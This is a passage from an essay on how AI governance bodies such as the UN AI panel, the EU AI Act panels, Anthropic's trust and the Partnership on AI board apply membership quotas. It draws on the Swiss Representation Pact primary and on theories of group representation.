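The last group includes Australia, Canada, Israel and Türkiye, and the table counts the US with it, as the UN does in its own elections. By this measure, the group has two and a half times its share. If seats were allocated by population, the Asia-Pacific group would have more than half the panel. A measure based on published AI research would probably favour the western group and China. The Assembly didn't choose between these measures, so the Secretary-General could call many different panels balanced.

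Mansbridge wanted members of a group in office partly because they know its situation from experience, but nationality is also only a rough guide to whose situation a member knows. Of the eight members from African countries, four hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. They may still have ties to the countries they count for. The member from Burkina Faso, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg and co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a researcher who left a country decades ago counts the same towards the ceiling as one who has always worked there.

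The Assembly required the 40 members, once appointed, to choose two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In the model's terms, this is a committee election with *k* = 2 and a floor of one for each group. In March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

### One vote on forty people

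The Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list as a slate, so states could accept or reject all 40 people but not choose among them. The United Nations' meeting summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, lists 117 votes in favour, two against (Paraguay and the US) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states recorded no vote.

The US, which had asked for the recorded vote, objected mainly to the UN having such a panel. Its representative called the panel and a related series of UN meetings on AI a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role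 at a large state-owned bank, and saw a possible conflict of interest. The summary does not include reasons for Paraguay's or Tunisia's votes.

Other states objected to the vote itself. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, regretted the call for a vote. Mexico also regretted a vote on the whole list, and praised the list's balance of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development. China and Iran asked the panel to take account of developing countries' needs. No speaker in the summary complained that the list left out a particular region or community.

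Ukraine's abstention shows how little a slate vote records about a state's views of individual candidates. On an approval ballot, a state with doubts about one expert could have approved the other 39. In the slate vote, Ukraine had to give one answer for all 40, and the record would have been the same if it had disliked half the list.

The lopsided result doesn't show that states thought this was the best possible list. Even if two thirds of them had preferred a list with more members from Africa and Latin America, they would still have voted for this one if they preferred it to having no panel, because the alternative wasn't on offer. The Secretary-General therefore had most of the power over the panel's composition, and could have proposed any list that a majority of voting states preferred to having no panel.

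Voting on a whole slate protects the balance of a panel. If states had voted on each name separately, they might have rejected a few people from the same region, or mostly women, and the remaining panel could have failed the Assembly's criteria. A vote under quotas would avoid this, because states could choose among the candidates but only a committee that met the quotas could be elected. But it would also let states reject experts for political reasons, which may be a good reason not to hold such a vote for a scientific panel.

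### The EU's scientific panel

The EU went much further in writing its quotas down. Its scientific panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and also supports national authorities. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains these rules on who may sit on it:

- The panel has no more than 60 members, and the Commission appoints them for two years.
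- Each country in the EU or the European Economic Area (EEA) has at least one national on the panel and no more than three.
- Nationals of these countries make up at least four fifths of the members.
- The Commission ensures gender balance "to the extent possible", and prefers the underrepresented gender when two candidates are equally qualified.

The EEA adds Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway to the 27 EU countries, so there are 30 national floors. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) set the number of seats at 60, which makes the four-fifths floor 48. The national floors account for 30 of those 48 seats, so at least 18 more must go to nationals of the same 30 countries, and at most 12 can go to anyone else. The Commission could have left out other nationals entirely, because three people from each of the 30 countries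 would more than fill the panel.

These quotas are easy to apply if the Commission scores each applicant separately. Each country's nationals are a group within the larger group of EU and EEA nationals, and Bredereck and colleagues' simple count works for nested groups like these.

Expertise is harder to include in the count. The call lists eight areas, such as cyber risks, model evaluation and measuring computing power, and requires each applicant to show expertise in at least one. One person may cover several, so the expertise groups overlap with each other as well as with the country groups. The Commission avoided this difficulty by setting no minimum number of experts for any area. It must ensure suitable expertise overall, but it decides when coverage is good enough.

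#### Checking the published list

The European Commission publishes the 60 members' names with one nationality for each. As of November 2026, 49 were nationals of EU or EEA countries, one more than the minimum.

| Nationals on the panel | EU and EEA countries |
|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania |
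| One | The 16 other countries |
| None | Liechtenstein |

The remaining 11 members are two each from Canada, the UK and the US, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. The Swiss member counts towards the 12 seats open to other nationals because Switzerland isn't in the EEA. The regulation doesn't cap the number of members from any one of these countries, so it would have allowed 12 Americans.

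Liechtenstein's missing seat doesn't break the rules. The floor guarantees a country a seat only if it has an applicant who meets the criteria and the panel can still cover the relevant areas of expertise well enough. The list doesn't include the reason, but the lack of a suitable applicant seems more likely, since Liechtenstein has only about 40,000 people and one seat in 60 would rarely decide whether the panel covers eight areas.

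The provisos make the national floors soft, like those in Aziz's rule, but here expertise can override them. The four-fifths requirement has no such exception. It is less clear whether expertise could also override the ceiling of three, because the article puts the floor and ceiling in the same sentence as both provisos, but the regulation's introductory text gives three as the limit "in any event". The question hasn't arisen, since no country has more than three members.

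A panel that meets a minimum for representation when it is appointed can fall below it later. Sixteen countries have exactly one national on the panel, and each would lose its representation if that person left. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants, but when replacing a member it has to "aim to ensure" geographical representation, a weaker duty than the one that applies when it first selects the panel. If the reserve list has nobody from the departing member's country, the Commission may hold a new call or appoint someone from elsewhere.

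These floors also protect countries equally, whatever their size. Malta, with about half a million people, has a guaranteed seat, and Germany, with more than 80 million, can have at most three. This helps small countries much more than any proportional rule could. But it doesn't help small groups inside a country, because a German of any background counts the same towards Germany's total.

#### A tie-break for gender

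The preference for the underrepresented gender is a tie-break, not a quota, and its effect depends on how finely the Commission grades applicants. Suppose one seat is left, women are underrepresented, and a man and a woman are the best remaining applicants. If assessors use a 100-point scale and give him 84 and her 83, the tie-break doesn't apply and he gets the seat. If they use three grades and rate both "excellent", the tie-break applies and she gets it.

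The Commission also has a general duty to seek gender balance as far as possible, which could affect the selection beyond the tie-break. But neither the duty nor the tie-break sets a minimum number of seats, so no particular result would clearly breach them. The published list gives members' nationality but not their gender, so it can't be used to check the outcome. The UN publishes the numbers of women and men on its panel, but it had no numerical target to compare them with.

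### The Advisory Forum

The AI Act's other advisory body for outsiders, the Advisory Forum, is much larger, and its members are chosen by the kind of interest they represent. According to the European Commission's *Article 67* page, the forum must include a balanced selection from industry, start-ups, small and medium-sized businesses, civil society and academia. It must also balance commercial with non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, smaller with larger businesses. The law sets no numbers for these requirements, but it reserves permanent places for the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity and for three European standards organisations.

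The European Commission selected 174 members of the AI Act's advisory forum from more than 700 applications. The 174 don't include the forum's five permanent members, according to the fundamental rights agency, FRA (2026). In its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission said the selection aimed to reflect gender and geographical balance, neither of which Article 67 mentions.

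Without numerical targets, people can disagree about whether the same membership is balanced. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profits, about 21% of the Forum's 174 members. ECNL, which has a member on the Forum, argues that this is too few because the law is meant to stop any one category of interest from dominating.

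If "balanced" means half the seats for each side, 87 members must be non-commercial, and the count of 36 doesn't show whether that many are. Academics can also represent non-commercial interests, and they may work at public universities that aren't registered as non-profits. On the other hand, some trade associations are legally non-profits but speak for businesses. A defined floor would at least have required the Commission to say whom it was counting.

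Civil-society groups had complained about the selection process before the Commission announced the members. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* asked how the Commission was choosing them, and argued that a formal forum would give underrepresented perspectives a more predictable way to be heard. According to ECNL, the selection ended nine months after the call closed. In the meantime, the Commission worked on guidance about prohibited and high-risk AI without the Forum's advice, so even a generous floor would not have given anyone a say in that work.

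#### An election with two seats

In November 2026 the Forum elected two co-chairs, whom the law requires it to choose by the same balance criteria. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the co-chair for the non-commercial side is a deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and the co-chair for the commercial side is the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese data analytics company.

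The results on seat thresholds suggest why such a requirement matters to the non-profits. With 174 voters and two seats, a proportional rule guarantees a seat only to a group with more than 174/3 = 58 votes. The non-profits have 36 members, well short of that number. The requirement guarantees that one co-chair comes from the Forum's non-commercial members, though that person could be an academic rather than someone from civil society.

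Reserving a co-chair seat for non-commercial members doesn't guarantee that they get the co-chair they want. Suppose the Forum had 100 commercial and 74 non-commercial members, and candidates P and Q were competing for the non-commercial seat. The 74 prefer P by 50 to 24. If everybody votes on both seats and the 100 commercial members support Q, Q wins by 124 votes to 50. If only the non-commercial members vote on that seat, P wins. The first procedure is only a quota on candidates, while the second is closer to one of Relia's representation constraints. The Commission's account of the meeting doesn't include the vote counts or the procedure the Forum used.

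### Company and non-profit boards

Companies can divide board seats among different groups of electors without regard to the directors' personal attributes. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's seven-seat board as it stood in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public. Ordinary shareholders elected two directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust was entitled to fill the other four seats, one of which was vacant.

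Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its stated mission of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It has five seats, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When an earlier trustee joined, Anthropic explained that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and that trustees have no financial stake in it. The trust agreement isn't public, as loops points out, so outsiders can't check whether it contains other membership rules.

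In October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the members as Stubbs, the head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the head of the Center for a New American Security, and the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. They come from different professions, and Stubbs is the trust's first physicist, but all four built their reputations at American institutions. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment three months earlier, it said the trustees were chosen for expertise across a wide range of areas. Its published descriptions mention no minimum number of members from any region or community.

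Filling seats one at a time also removes most of the protection a proportional rule could give. The trust appointed Bernanke in July and Stubbs in October, so each decision was in effect an election with *k* = 1, where the seat threshold is half the votes. If trustees decide by simple majority, any three of five who agree can choose every new colleague, and the other two have no guarantee of influencing any appointment. Filling two or more seats at once by a proportional rule would lower the threshold, but a board that replaces members as they leave can seldom do this.

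Anthropic's planned public share sale would have a similar result for the board seats that the trust doesn't control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust would generally elect a majority of the board, while a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders would have 50.1% of the votes for the other directors. If shareholders fill those seats by ordinary majority voting, the founders' company can choose all of them, just as the largest bloc takes every seat under top-*k* approval. Under a proportional rule with three seats, the remaining 49.9% of the votes would be enough to guarantee one seat. Kahn reports that critics think the plan would leave public shareholders little say over the company's direction.

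The Partnership on AI, founded in 2016, brings together companies, universities and civil-society groups. About five years after its founding, it announced changes to its board in *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*. It guaranteed a balance between directors from for-profit companies and directors from public-benefit organisations, which include non-profits, universities and public bodies. It also opened the for-profit seats to companies other than its founders, and planned to expand the board to 18 members with the help of a nominations committee. An even split would give each side nine seats, but the announcement doesn't define the balance. It also doesn't mention a separate minimum for civil society, so academics and public bodies could fill all the public-benefit seats.

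### What the procedures count and what they leave out

The five procedures use different attributes, and only the UN and EU scientific panels have numerical quotas that apply to every applicant.

| Body | Attributes with numbers | Attributes without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Nationality, affiliation | Gender, region, level of technological development, discipline |
| EU scientific panel | Nationality | Gender, areas of expertise |
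| EU Advisory Forum | Five permanent places for named institutions | Commercial or non-commercial interest, size of business, gender, region |
| Anthropic's trust | None published | Areas of expertise |
| Partnership on AI's board | None in the announcement | For-profit or public-benefit organisation |

None of them lists disability, ethnicity, class, language or indigenous status as an attribute to balance. Members may well belong to groups marginalised on these grounds, but the official totals don't record it and the rules don't require it, so a panel that lost its only disabled member would still meet every published quota.

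The rules also count each attribute separately, so they can miss people who combine two of them, as the two floors in the A–G election did. The Assembly asked for gender balance and for candidates from developing countries, but not for women from developing countries. If half of the UN panel's 40 members came from developing countries, the published total of 19 women would be consistent with all of the women coming from those countries, or none of them.

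If the appointing institution takes no account of an attribute, the chance that a group with that attribute has a member on the body depends on the body's size and the group's share of qualified applicants. The table shows the chance that the group has no member in that case, assuming the institution's choices amount to a random draw from a large pool.

| Group's share of qualified applicants | 5 seats | 40 seats | 60 seats |
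|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 77% | 13% | 5% |
| 1% | 95% | 67% | 55% |

Without a quota, a group that makes up a tenth of the qualified applicants will almost always have a member on a body as large as the UN or EU panel. On a body the size of Anthropic's trust, it will more often have none. A body would need about 300 seats to give a group with 1% of the applicants a 95% chance of having a member. These figures assume neutral selection, and bias against the group would make its absence more likely.

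A group's share of qualified applicants can be much smaller than its share of the population, because some requirements exclude people before selection begins. The EU panel requires proven scientific impact and either a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience. These requirements favour people who could afford a long education or had other ways into research. People may apply in any official EU language, but the panel's meetings and working documents are generally in English. The qualifications and the use of English both affect who can serve, although no rule mentions class or favours native English speakers.

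Lack of funding can have the same effect. The Commission reimburses the panel's experts for travel, but pays them only when it appoints them to particular tasks that the AI Office has requested. Other work, such as preparing for meetings and commenting on documents, can be unpaid, which is easier for someone with a university salary than for someone who works for a small community organisation. For the UN panel and related meetings, the Assembly encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily to the cost of travel from developing countries.

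A panel can also take account of a marginalised group by appointing people who study its situation. The EU regulation mentions expertise in fundamental rights and equality, and the call includes discrimination among the risks that applicants may specialise in. The fundamental rights agency's permanent place on the Advisory Forum may serve a similar purpose. In Pitkin's terms, appointing such experts aims at substantive representation without descriptive representation. An expert on disability discrimination can argue effectively for disabled people, but under these rules disabled people can neither elect nor remove that expert.

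## Who decides which groups are guaranteed seats?

Committee-election research can't settle whether a body like the UN panel should reserve seats for disabled people or for speakers of minority languages, because its models take that choice as given. In the model of Celis and colleagues, the groups, floors and ceilings are inputs, which the organisers set to suit the context and the result they want. Bredereck and colleagues define a "diversity specification" as any function that takes a committee and returns yes or no. Under that definition, requiring an even number of junior researchers is as acceptable as requiring a member from every region.

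This lets the same software serve different boards, but gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the inputs. In the A–G election, G won a seat only because somebody had added a floor for southern women. The choice of quotas is well documented in two real cases. A Swiss political movement put its quotas to a vote, and UN member states negotiated theirs.

### A vote on the quotas

Evéquoz, Rochel and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections*, describe a procedure they call the Representation Pact. Voters first decide which criteria the committee must meet, and later vote for candidates. Of the possible committees that meet the criteria, the one with the most votes wins.

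A citizens' movement called Appel Citoyen used the procedure in the Swiss canton of Valais, which was about to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. The movement held primaries to choose a list of candidates for each of eight districts, 96 people in all. Two of the paper's authors sat on the movement's board.

After an internal consultation, the board proposed three criteria:

- **Gender:** equal numbers of men and women overall, with a difference of at most one in each district.
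- **Age:** a minimum share of places in each district for people aged 18 to 30, 31 to 65 and over 65.
- **Region:** places reserved for municipalities within each district, according to their population.

Before people voted on the criteria, the movement published how each one would translate into seats. Anyone living in Valais, including foreigners, could register online to vote, using a copy of their ID. Of the 453 people who registered, 347 voted.

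| Criterion | Yes | No | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 19.6% | 5.5% |
| Age | 76.9% | 17.6% | 5.5% |
| Region | 70.0% | 21.6% | 8.4% |

The movement then invited people to stand and told them that all three criteria would apply. Seventy-seven men and 74 women stood. Three months after the first vote, 1,308 of 1,905 registered voters took part in the second. They could vote for as many candidates as their district had places, and their ballots didn't have to meet the criteria. An integer program like the one described earlier found the winners in less than a second.

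The 96 winners were 48 men and 48 women. Twenty-seven were aged 18 to 30, 54 were 31 to 65, and 15 were over 65. They came from 40 of the 63 municipalities in the eight districts.

In the second vote, some groups had only as many candidates as reserved places, so 31 of the 96 winners were certain of a place before anyone voted.

### What the criteria changed in one district

The criteria had their largest effect in the district of Monthey, where 28 candidates competed for 17 places. The 13 candidates with the most votes all won, but the criteria decided who got the other four places. The table shows the next five candidates by votes, who all lost, and the four who won those places.

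| Candidate | Gender, age and region | Votes | Elected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Man, 31–65, region 1 | 64 | No |
| O | Man, 31–65, region 1 | 58 | No |
| P | Woman, 18–30, region 1 | 57 | No |
| Q | Woman, 31–65, region 2 | 56 | No |
| R | Man, 18–30, region 1 | 56 | No |
| S | Man, 31–65, region 3 | 49 | Yes |
| T | Man, over 65, region 1 | 47 | Yes |
| W | Woman, 31–65, region 3 | 45 | Yes |
| Z | Man, over 65, region 1 | 27 | Yes |

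The criteria required three seats for Region 3, but only one of the top 13 candidates came from there. They also required four seats for people over 65, but only two were in the top 13. The winning list had 1,440 votes, about 4% fewer than the 1,507 for the 17 most popular candidates. In four of the eight districts, the criteria did not reduce the vote total.

The published votes also show that in Monthey, the region criterion alone would have reduced the winning list's total by 19 votes and the age criterion alone by 39. The gender criterion alone would not have reduced it, because a list of eight men and nine women could still have had all 1,507 votes. Removing the gender criterion while keeping the other two wouldn't have changed any of the winners, so the candidates who lost seats to the quotas lost them because of age and region. Evéquoz and colleagues observe that people routinely set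 gender quotas against competence, while hardly anyone complains that a politician was chosen for living in a particular district.

The size of a floor can matter as much as having one. The paper describes the age criterion as at least 10% each for the youngest and oldest groups, which would be two places out of 17. But the table published before the vote gave each of these groups four places in Monthey, as a 20% floor would. With a floor of two, the two over-65s in the top 13 would have met it, and N and O would have won instead of T and Z.

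### Advice from the Swiss case

Evéquoz and colleagues recommend consulting the public about which criteria to put to the vote, for example through a petition or a group of people drawn by lot. They suggest limiting the vote to about three criteria, so that voters can follow the consequences, and holding it before anyone knows who will stand. Floors should leave some seats unreserved. Voters could also agree on a tie-break in advance and rank the criteria, so that the organisers know which to relax if no committee can meet them all.

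Much of the other advice is about trust. One local commentator wrote that a robot had chosen the candidates. People who lost to someone with fewer votes wanted to know why. The movement had published the anonymised ballots and the code, so anyone with the skills could repeat the count, but most people need a simpler explanation, such as the one above about region 3 and the over-65s. The organisers also struggled to explain that the criteria applied to the list as a whole, not to each person on it.

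The criteria may have helped recruit candidates. One woman wrote in a newspaper that she stood because the system gave women a real chance of being elected, and because for once she could be sure nobody wanted her only for appearances. Nearly half the candidates were women. This evidence is weak, since there was no similar primary without quotas for comparison, and a movement like this one might have attracted many women anyway.

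The paper suggests that companies and associations could use the same procedure for their boards, with shareholders or members voting on the criteria first. An AI governance board with no electorate would have to decide whom to ask about the criteria.

### Would a majority reserve seats for a minority?

Voters in Valais easily approved all three criteria, but almost every voter belonged to a group that would get places under each one, since everybody has an age and lives somewhere, and nearly everybody counted as a man or a woman. A proposal to reserve a seat for disabled people or recent immigrants would be a harder test, because most voters would be reserving a place for a group they don't belong to. Foreigners could vote on the criteria, but none concerned nationality, and voters could only accept or reject what the board had proposed.

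If all voters decide by majority whether a group gets a reserved seat, a group with 12% of the voters needs support from about 43% of everyone else, even if all its own members vote yes. A group with 2% needs about 49%. A small group that loses under top-*k* approval because the majority outvotes it can therefore also be outvoted when it asks for a reserved seat. Its chances may be better in that vote, because some people who wouldn't vote for a minority candidate might agree in principle that the minority should have a seat, but the Swiss case doesn't test this.

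Turnout is another concern. About 260 people voted for the gender criterion, which then applied to an election with 1,308 voters. People who vote on quotas may care more about diversity than those who don't. That would have helped a minority here, but opponents of a quota could organise just as easily.

A constitution can protect a group from future majorities. India's constitution, for example, reserves parliamentary seats for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that have faced historic discrimination. Evéquoz and colleagues see such rules as stable but slow to adapt to social change, so they want criteria that voters can modify. However, this would also let a majority remove a criterion that protects a minority.

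A less drastic option would be to choose the criteria by a proportional rule, as if they were candidates. If an organisation adopted nine criteria from a longer list, a group with 12% of the votes that agreed on one criterion would be large enough to qualify for justified representation. But the nine criteria might be impossible to meet together, and larger groups could use their share of the choices to reserve seats for themselves.

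### Quotas set by negotiation

UN member states spent about eight months negotiating how to set up the scientific panel on AI, and the limits on its membership changed several times. At first, states weren't sure who should choose its members. *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, summarises the 19 March text, which proposed 20 experts appointed by the Secretary-General and a 40-member advisory committee elected by the General Assembly. By 15 May, a single panel of 40, chosen by a separate appointment committee, had replaced that arrangement, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). States would elect half of the appointment committee and the Secretary-General would appoint the rest.

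From June onwards, every draft had the Secretary-General recommend 40 people and the Assembly appoint them. The argument moved to the conditions on the list, which the drafts of 4 June, 24 June and 17 July and the UN General Assembly's final text of 26 August set out as follows:

| Condition | 4 June | 24 June | 17 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most two members of one nationality | No | Yes | No | Yes |
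| At most two members with one affiliation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Consideration for member states' nominations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Account taken of different levels of technological development | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Neither limit ensures much diversity without the other. Under the June text, all 40 members could have worked for the same company, as long as they came from at least 20 countries. Under the July text, all 40 could have been American, as long as they worked for at least 20 organisations. The final text rules out both. But it doesn't limit how many members can come from one industry, so 20 technology companies could have two members each.

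The two ambassadors leading the talks, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), called the July text the final draft. They put it under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a state objects, and gave states until 1 p.m. the next day. But the text adopted in August brought back the nationality limit and the states' nominations.

The drafts don't record who asked for either limit, but positions on who should control the panel are better documented. In March, the G77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for governments to sit in a plenary and elect the panel's leadership, with "equitable geographical representation" at all levels (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2025). It strongly rejected a separate selection committee. At the adoption in August, the G77 again stressed participation in nominations.

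Wealthier countries mostly wanted to keep governments at a distance from the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for the developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the EU told the Assembly that it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first. Oweke writes that independence from large technology companies was much less controversial, though four of the 40 members appointed hold their main posts at such companies in the US.

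These positions may explain the two limits. A cap on nationality mostly restrains countries with many prominent AI researchers, which would suit the developing countries. A cap on affiliation restrains large companies and universities, which fits the wider agreement about industry. This is a guess, though, and small rich countries also had reason to want a cap on nationality.

Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion*, warned that both limits could exclude leading experts, especially people with two nationalities or several employers. The article also reports that civil society, academics, industry and affected communities were invited to only two sessions, each a couple of hours long. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) had asked states to give such groups a broader role in selecting the members, but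 states did not do so.

The states unsurprisingly agreed on a number of seats by nationality but only on balance for characteristics such as gender, because their negotiators were there to represent countries. Developing countries had a bloc of 134 states to argue for them, but a marginalised community inside one of those states had to rely on its own government, which in some cases may be responsible for marginalising it.

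### What should the number be based on?

Once people agree that a group should have seats, they still have to decide how many. Celis and colleagues show how to express several rules as floors and ceilings. For strict proportionality, they multiply a group's share of the voters by *k*, then round down for the floor and up for the ceiling, as Brams did. Under "degressive" proportionality, small groups get more than their proportional share. One version, based on Lionel Penrose's square-root law, allocates seats in proportion to the square root of each group's population.

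Other shares could go into the same formula. Suppose a country sets up a board of 20 to oversee AI in public services and wants a floor for each of its four language communities. The table gives each community's share by different measures and the floor each share produces, rounded down. "People affected" means people whose benefit claims an AI system assesses, and "users" means people who choose to use the government's AI services.

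| Yardstick | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60%: 12 seats | 25%: 5 seats | 10%: 2 seats | 5%: 1 seat |
| People affected | 40%: 8 seats | 25%: 5 seats | 20%: 4 seats | 15%: 3 seats |
| Users | 70%: 14 seats | 20%: 4 seats | 8%: 1 seat | 2%: none |
| Qualified applicants | 80%: 16 seats | 15%: 3 seats | 4%: none | 1%: none |
| Square root of population | 8 seats | 5 seats | 3 seats | 2 seats |
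| Equal seats per group | 5 seats | 5 seats | 5 seats | 5 seats |

Speakers of language 4 are guaranteed anything from no seats to five, and every row has a respectable argument behind it.

Population is easy to measure and hard to manipulate, but it doesn't reflect how much a group has at stake. Counting the people affected takes those stakes into account, so it seems a better fit for a board that oversees benefit decisions. But it is hard to agree on who is affected, because benefit decisions also affect claimants' children and taxpayers. Many of the people an AI system affects never find out about it, so somebody would have to estimate their number.

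Users are easier to count because the services keep records, but counting them favours groups with good access to the technology. People who can't use a service because it doesn't work in their language aren't counted, which lowers the number of seats their community is guaranteed, even though the board ought to hear about this kind of problem.

A floor based on qualified applicants can always be met if there are enough applicants to fill the board. With 200 applicants, only two are from the language 4 community, so the board couldn't meet a floor of three or five for that community without recruiting more applicants from it. However, when barriers such as the cost of a PhD keep members of a group from becoming qualified, they also lower the group's floor. This approach makes most sense for someone who thinks the selection is unfair but the required qualifications are fair.

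Giving every group the same number of seats helps the smallest groups most. The European Commission comes close to this by giving each country between one and three nationals on its scientific panel. But the result depends heavily on how the groups are defined. Suppose four language groups have five seats each. If two dialects of language 1 are then counted as separate groups, there are five groups with four seats each, and speakers of language 1 go from five seats to eight. Countries' settled borders limit this kind of manipulation, but ethnic and linguistic groups often have no settled boundaries.

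The Swiss primary in Monthey used different standards for different quotas. The movement based the minimum number of places for each of the four regions on population, which gave them five, four, three and two. Basing the minimums on the regions' shares of the 28 candidates would have given eight, four, two and one. The gender quota was based on parity, and the age minimums didn't follow the candidates' shares either.

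### Which groups have a claim?

Each measure of representation needs a list of groups to apply to. Roughly a tenth of people are left-handed, but almost nobody thinks left-handed people should have a tenth of the seats. Political theorists who defend group representation have tried to explain why some other groups have a stronger claim.

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young argued for guaranteed representation only for oppressed or disadvantaged groups, because privileged groups are already heard. She counted violence, exploitation and exclusion from useful work among the forms of oppression. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), she added that representatives from these groups bring what she called a social perspective. People in similar social positions have similar experiences and notice similar problems, but they may draw opposite conclusions from them.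 On this view, two women on a board could disagree about every policy and still both contribute a perspective that an all-male board would lack.

Anne Phillips, in *The Politics of Presence* (1995), put more weight on a group's absence. She argued that if a group holds far fewer positions than its numbers would suggest, something is probably keeping its members out, and those who defend the situation should have to explain it. She also argued that choosing between parties' policies isn't enough, because excluded groups had little part in drawing them up, and that someone from the group has to be present while policies are still being developed.

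Melissa Williams proposed a stricter test in *Voice, Trust, and Memory* (1998). She defended representation for groups that have faced discrimination in the past and are still unequal today. Members of these groups also don't choose to belong, can't easily leave, and face negative ideas about who they are. Her main examples were women and African Americans.

In Mansbridge's argument, a group's claim to guaranteed seats depends on its circumstances and weakens when those change. She also distinguished between discussing a question and voting on it. For example, left-handed people should be heard when a committee discusses the design of surgical instruments, but they don't need a proportional share of its votes. So a panel that mainly writes reports might need only a few people with a certain perspective, while a board that votes on conflicting interests has more reason to give each side its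 proportional share.

The theorists would disagree about the Valais criteria. Women pass Williams's test, but young people do not, because they grow out of the group, and neither do residents of region 3, because they can move. Phillips would ask whether young people were in fact missing from politics. Voters supported the age criterion slightly more than the gender criterion, so majority support is a poor guide to which groups have the strongest claim in theory.

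AI systems can also create groups that fit none of these accounts well. People wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection system may have no shared history and may not know the others exist, so they would fail Williams's test. Mansbridge's point about interests that have not yet taken shape fits them better, but it is hard to see who could nominate a member for them.

### Frozen identities and self-appointed spokespeople

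One objection to all these claims is that reserving a seat for a group treats the group as more uniform and permanent than it is. Mansbridge and others call this essentialism, the idea that all women, for example, have something in common that no man could understand. Evéquoz and colleagues answer that the case for such seats rests on experience and doesn't require a shared nature. They add that voters can change the criteria before each election, so the criteria don't define anyone permanently.

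That answer works for a movement's primary, but it is less reassuring for a group whose seat depends on the majority's goodwill, for the reason given above. Young took the objection seriously and was wary of reserved seats herself, because she thought they could freeze both a group's identity and its relations with others. She preferred more flexible methods where these would work. A compromise would be to guarantee the seat for a fixed period and then require a review of whether the group is still excluded. Someone other than the seat's holder should conduct the review, since the holder has an obvious interest in keeping the category.

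A second objection is that it's unclear who should speak for the group. Once a board announces a seat for, say, indigenous peoples, organisations will compete to fill it, and the loudest or best funded may have little support among the people they claim to represent. The philosophers' arguments establish at most that the group should be present, which doesn't give any particular person a mandate to speak for it.

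The obvious remedy is to let the group elect its own member, but then someone has to keep a list of who belongs. Giving the group two or more seats would also help, because its members could disagree in public, making it harder for any one of them to claim to speak for everyone. Boards without quotas have the same problem, since men on an all-male board make decisions on women's behalf without a mandate from them.

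### Recording who belongs

Appel Citoyen asked candidates for their name, age, gender and place of residence, and published how it had classified them so that anyone could spot mistakes. Evéquoz and colleagues recommend that every candidate fit exactly one category of each criterion. This rule keeps the count easy to explain, but people of mixed ethnicity or non-binary gender may not fit. No candidate in the primary identified as anything other than male or female. The rule isn't mathematically necessary, since the model of Celis and colleagues allows groups to overlap.

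Publishing that someone is disabled or gay could put them at risk, while publishing their age is fairly harmless. EU data-protection law gives extra protection to information about health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A board could let people identify themselves in confidence and publish only the totals, but outsiders would then have to trust the totals, and false claims would be harder to catch. Demanding proof would discourage some of the people the seat is for.

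Some quotas are also illegal. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that allowed exceptions for individual circumstances. In 2022, judges in Los Angeles struck down two Californian laws, one requiring company boards to include women and the other requiring them to include members of underrepresented communities. The same year, the EU adopted a directive that set a target for large listed companies to have 40% of their non-executive directors come from the underrepresented sex by mid-2026. For a board that recruits internationally, a quota encouraged in one country may therefore be unlawful in another.

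## Which assumptions of political elections fail for AI boards?

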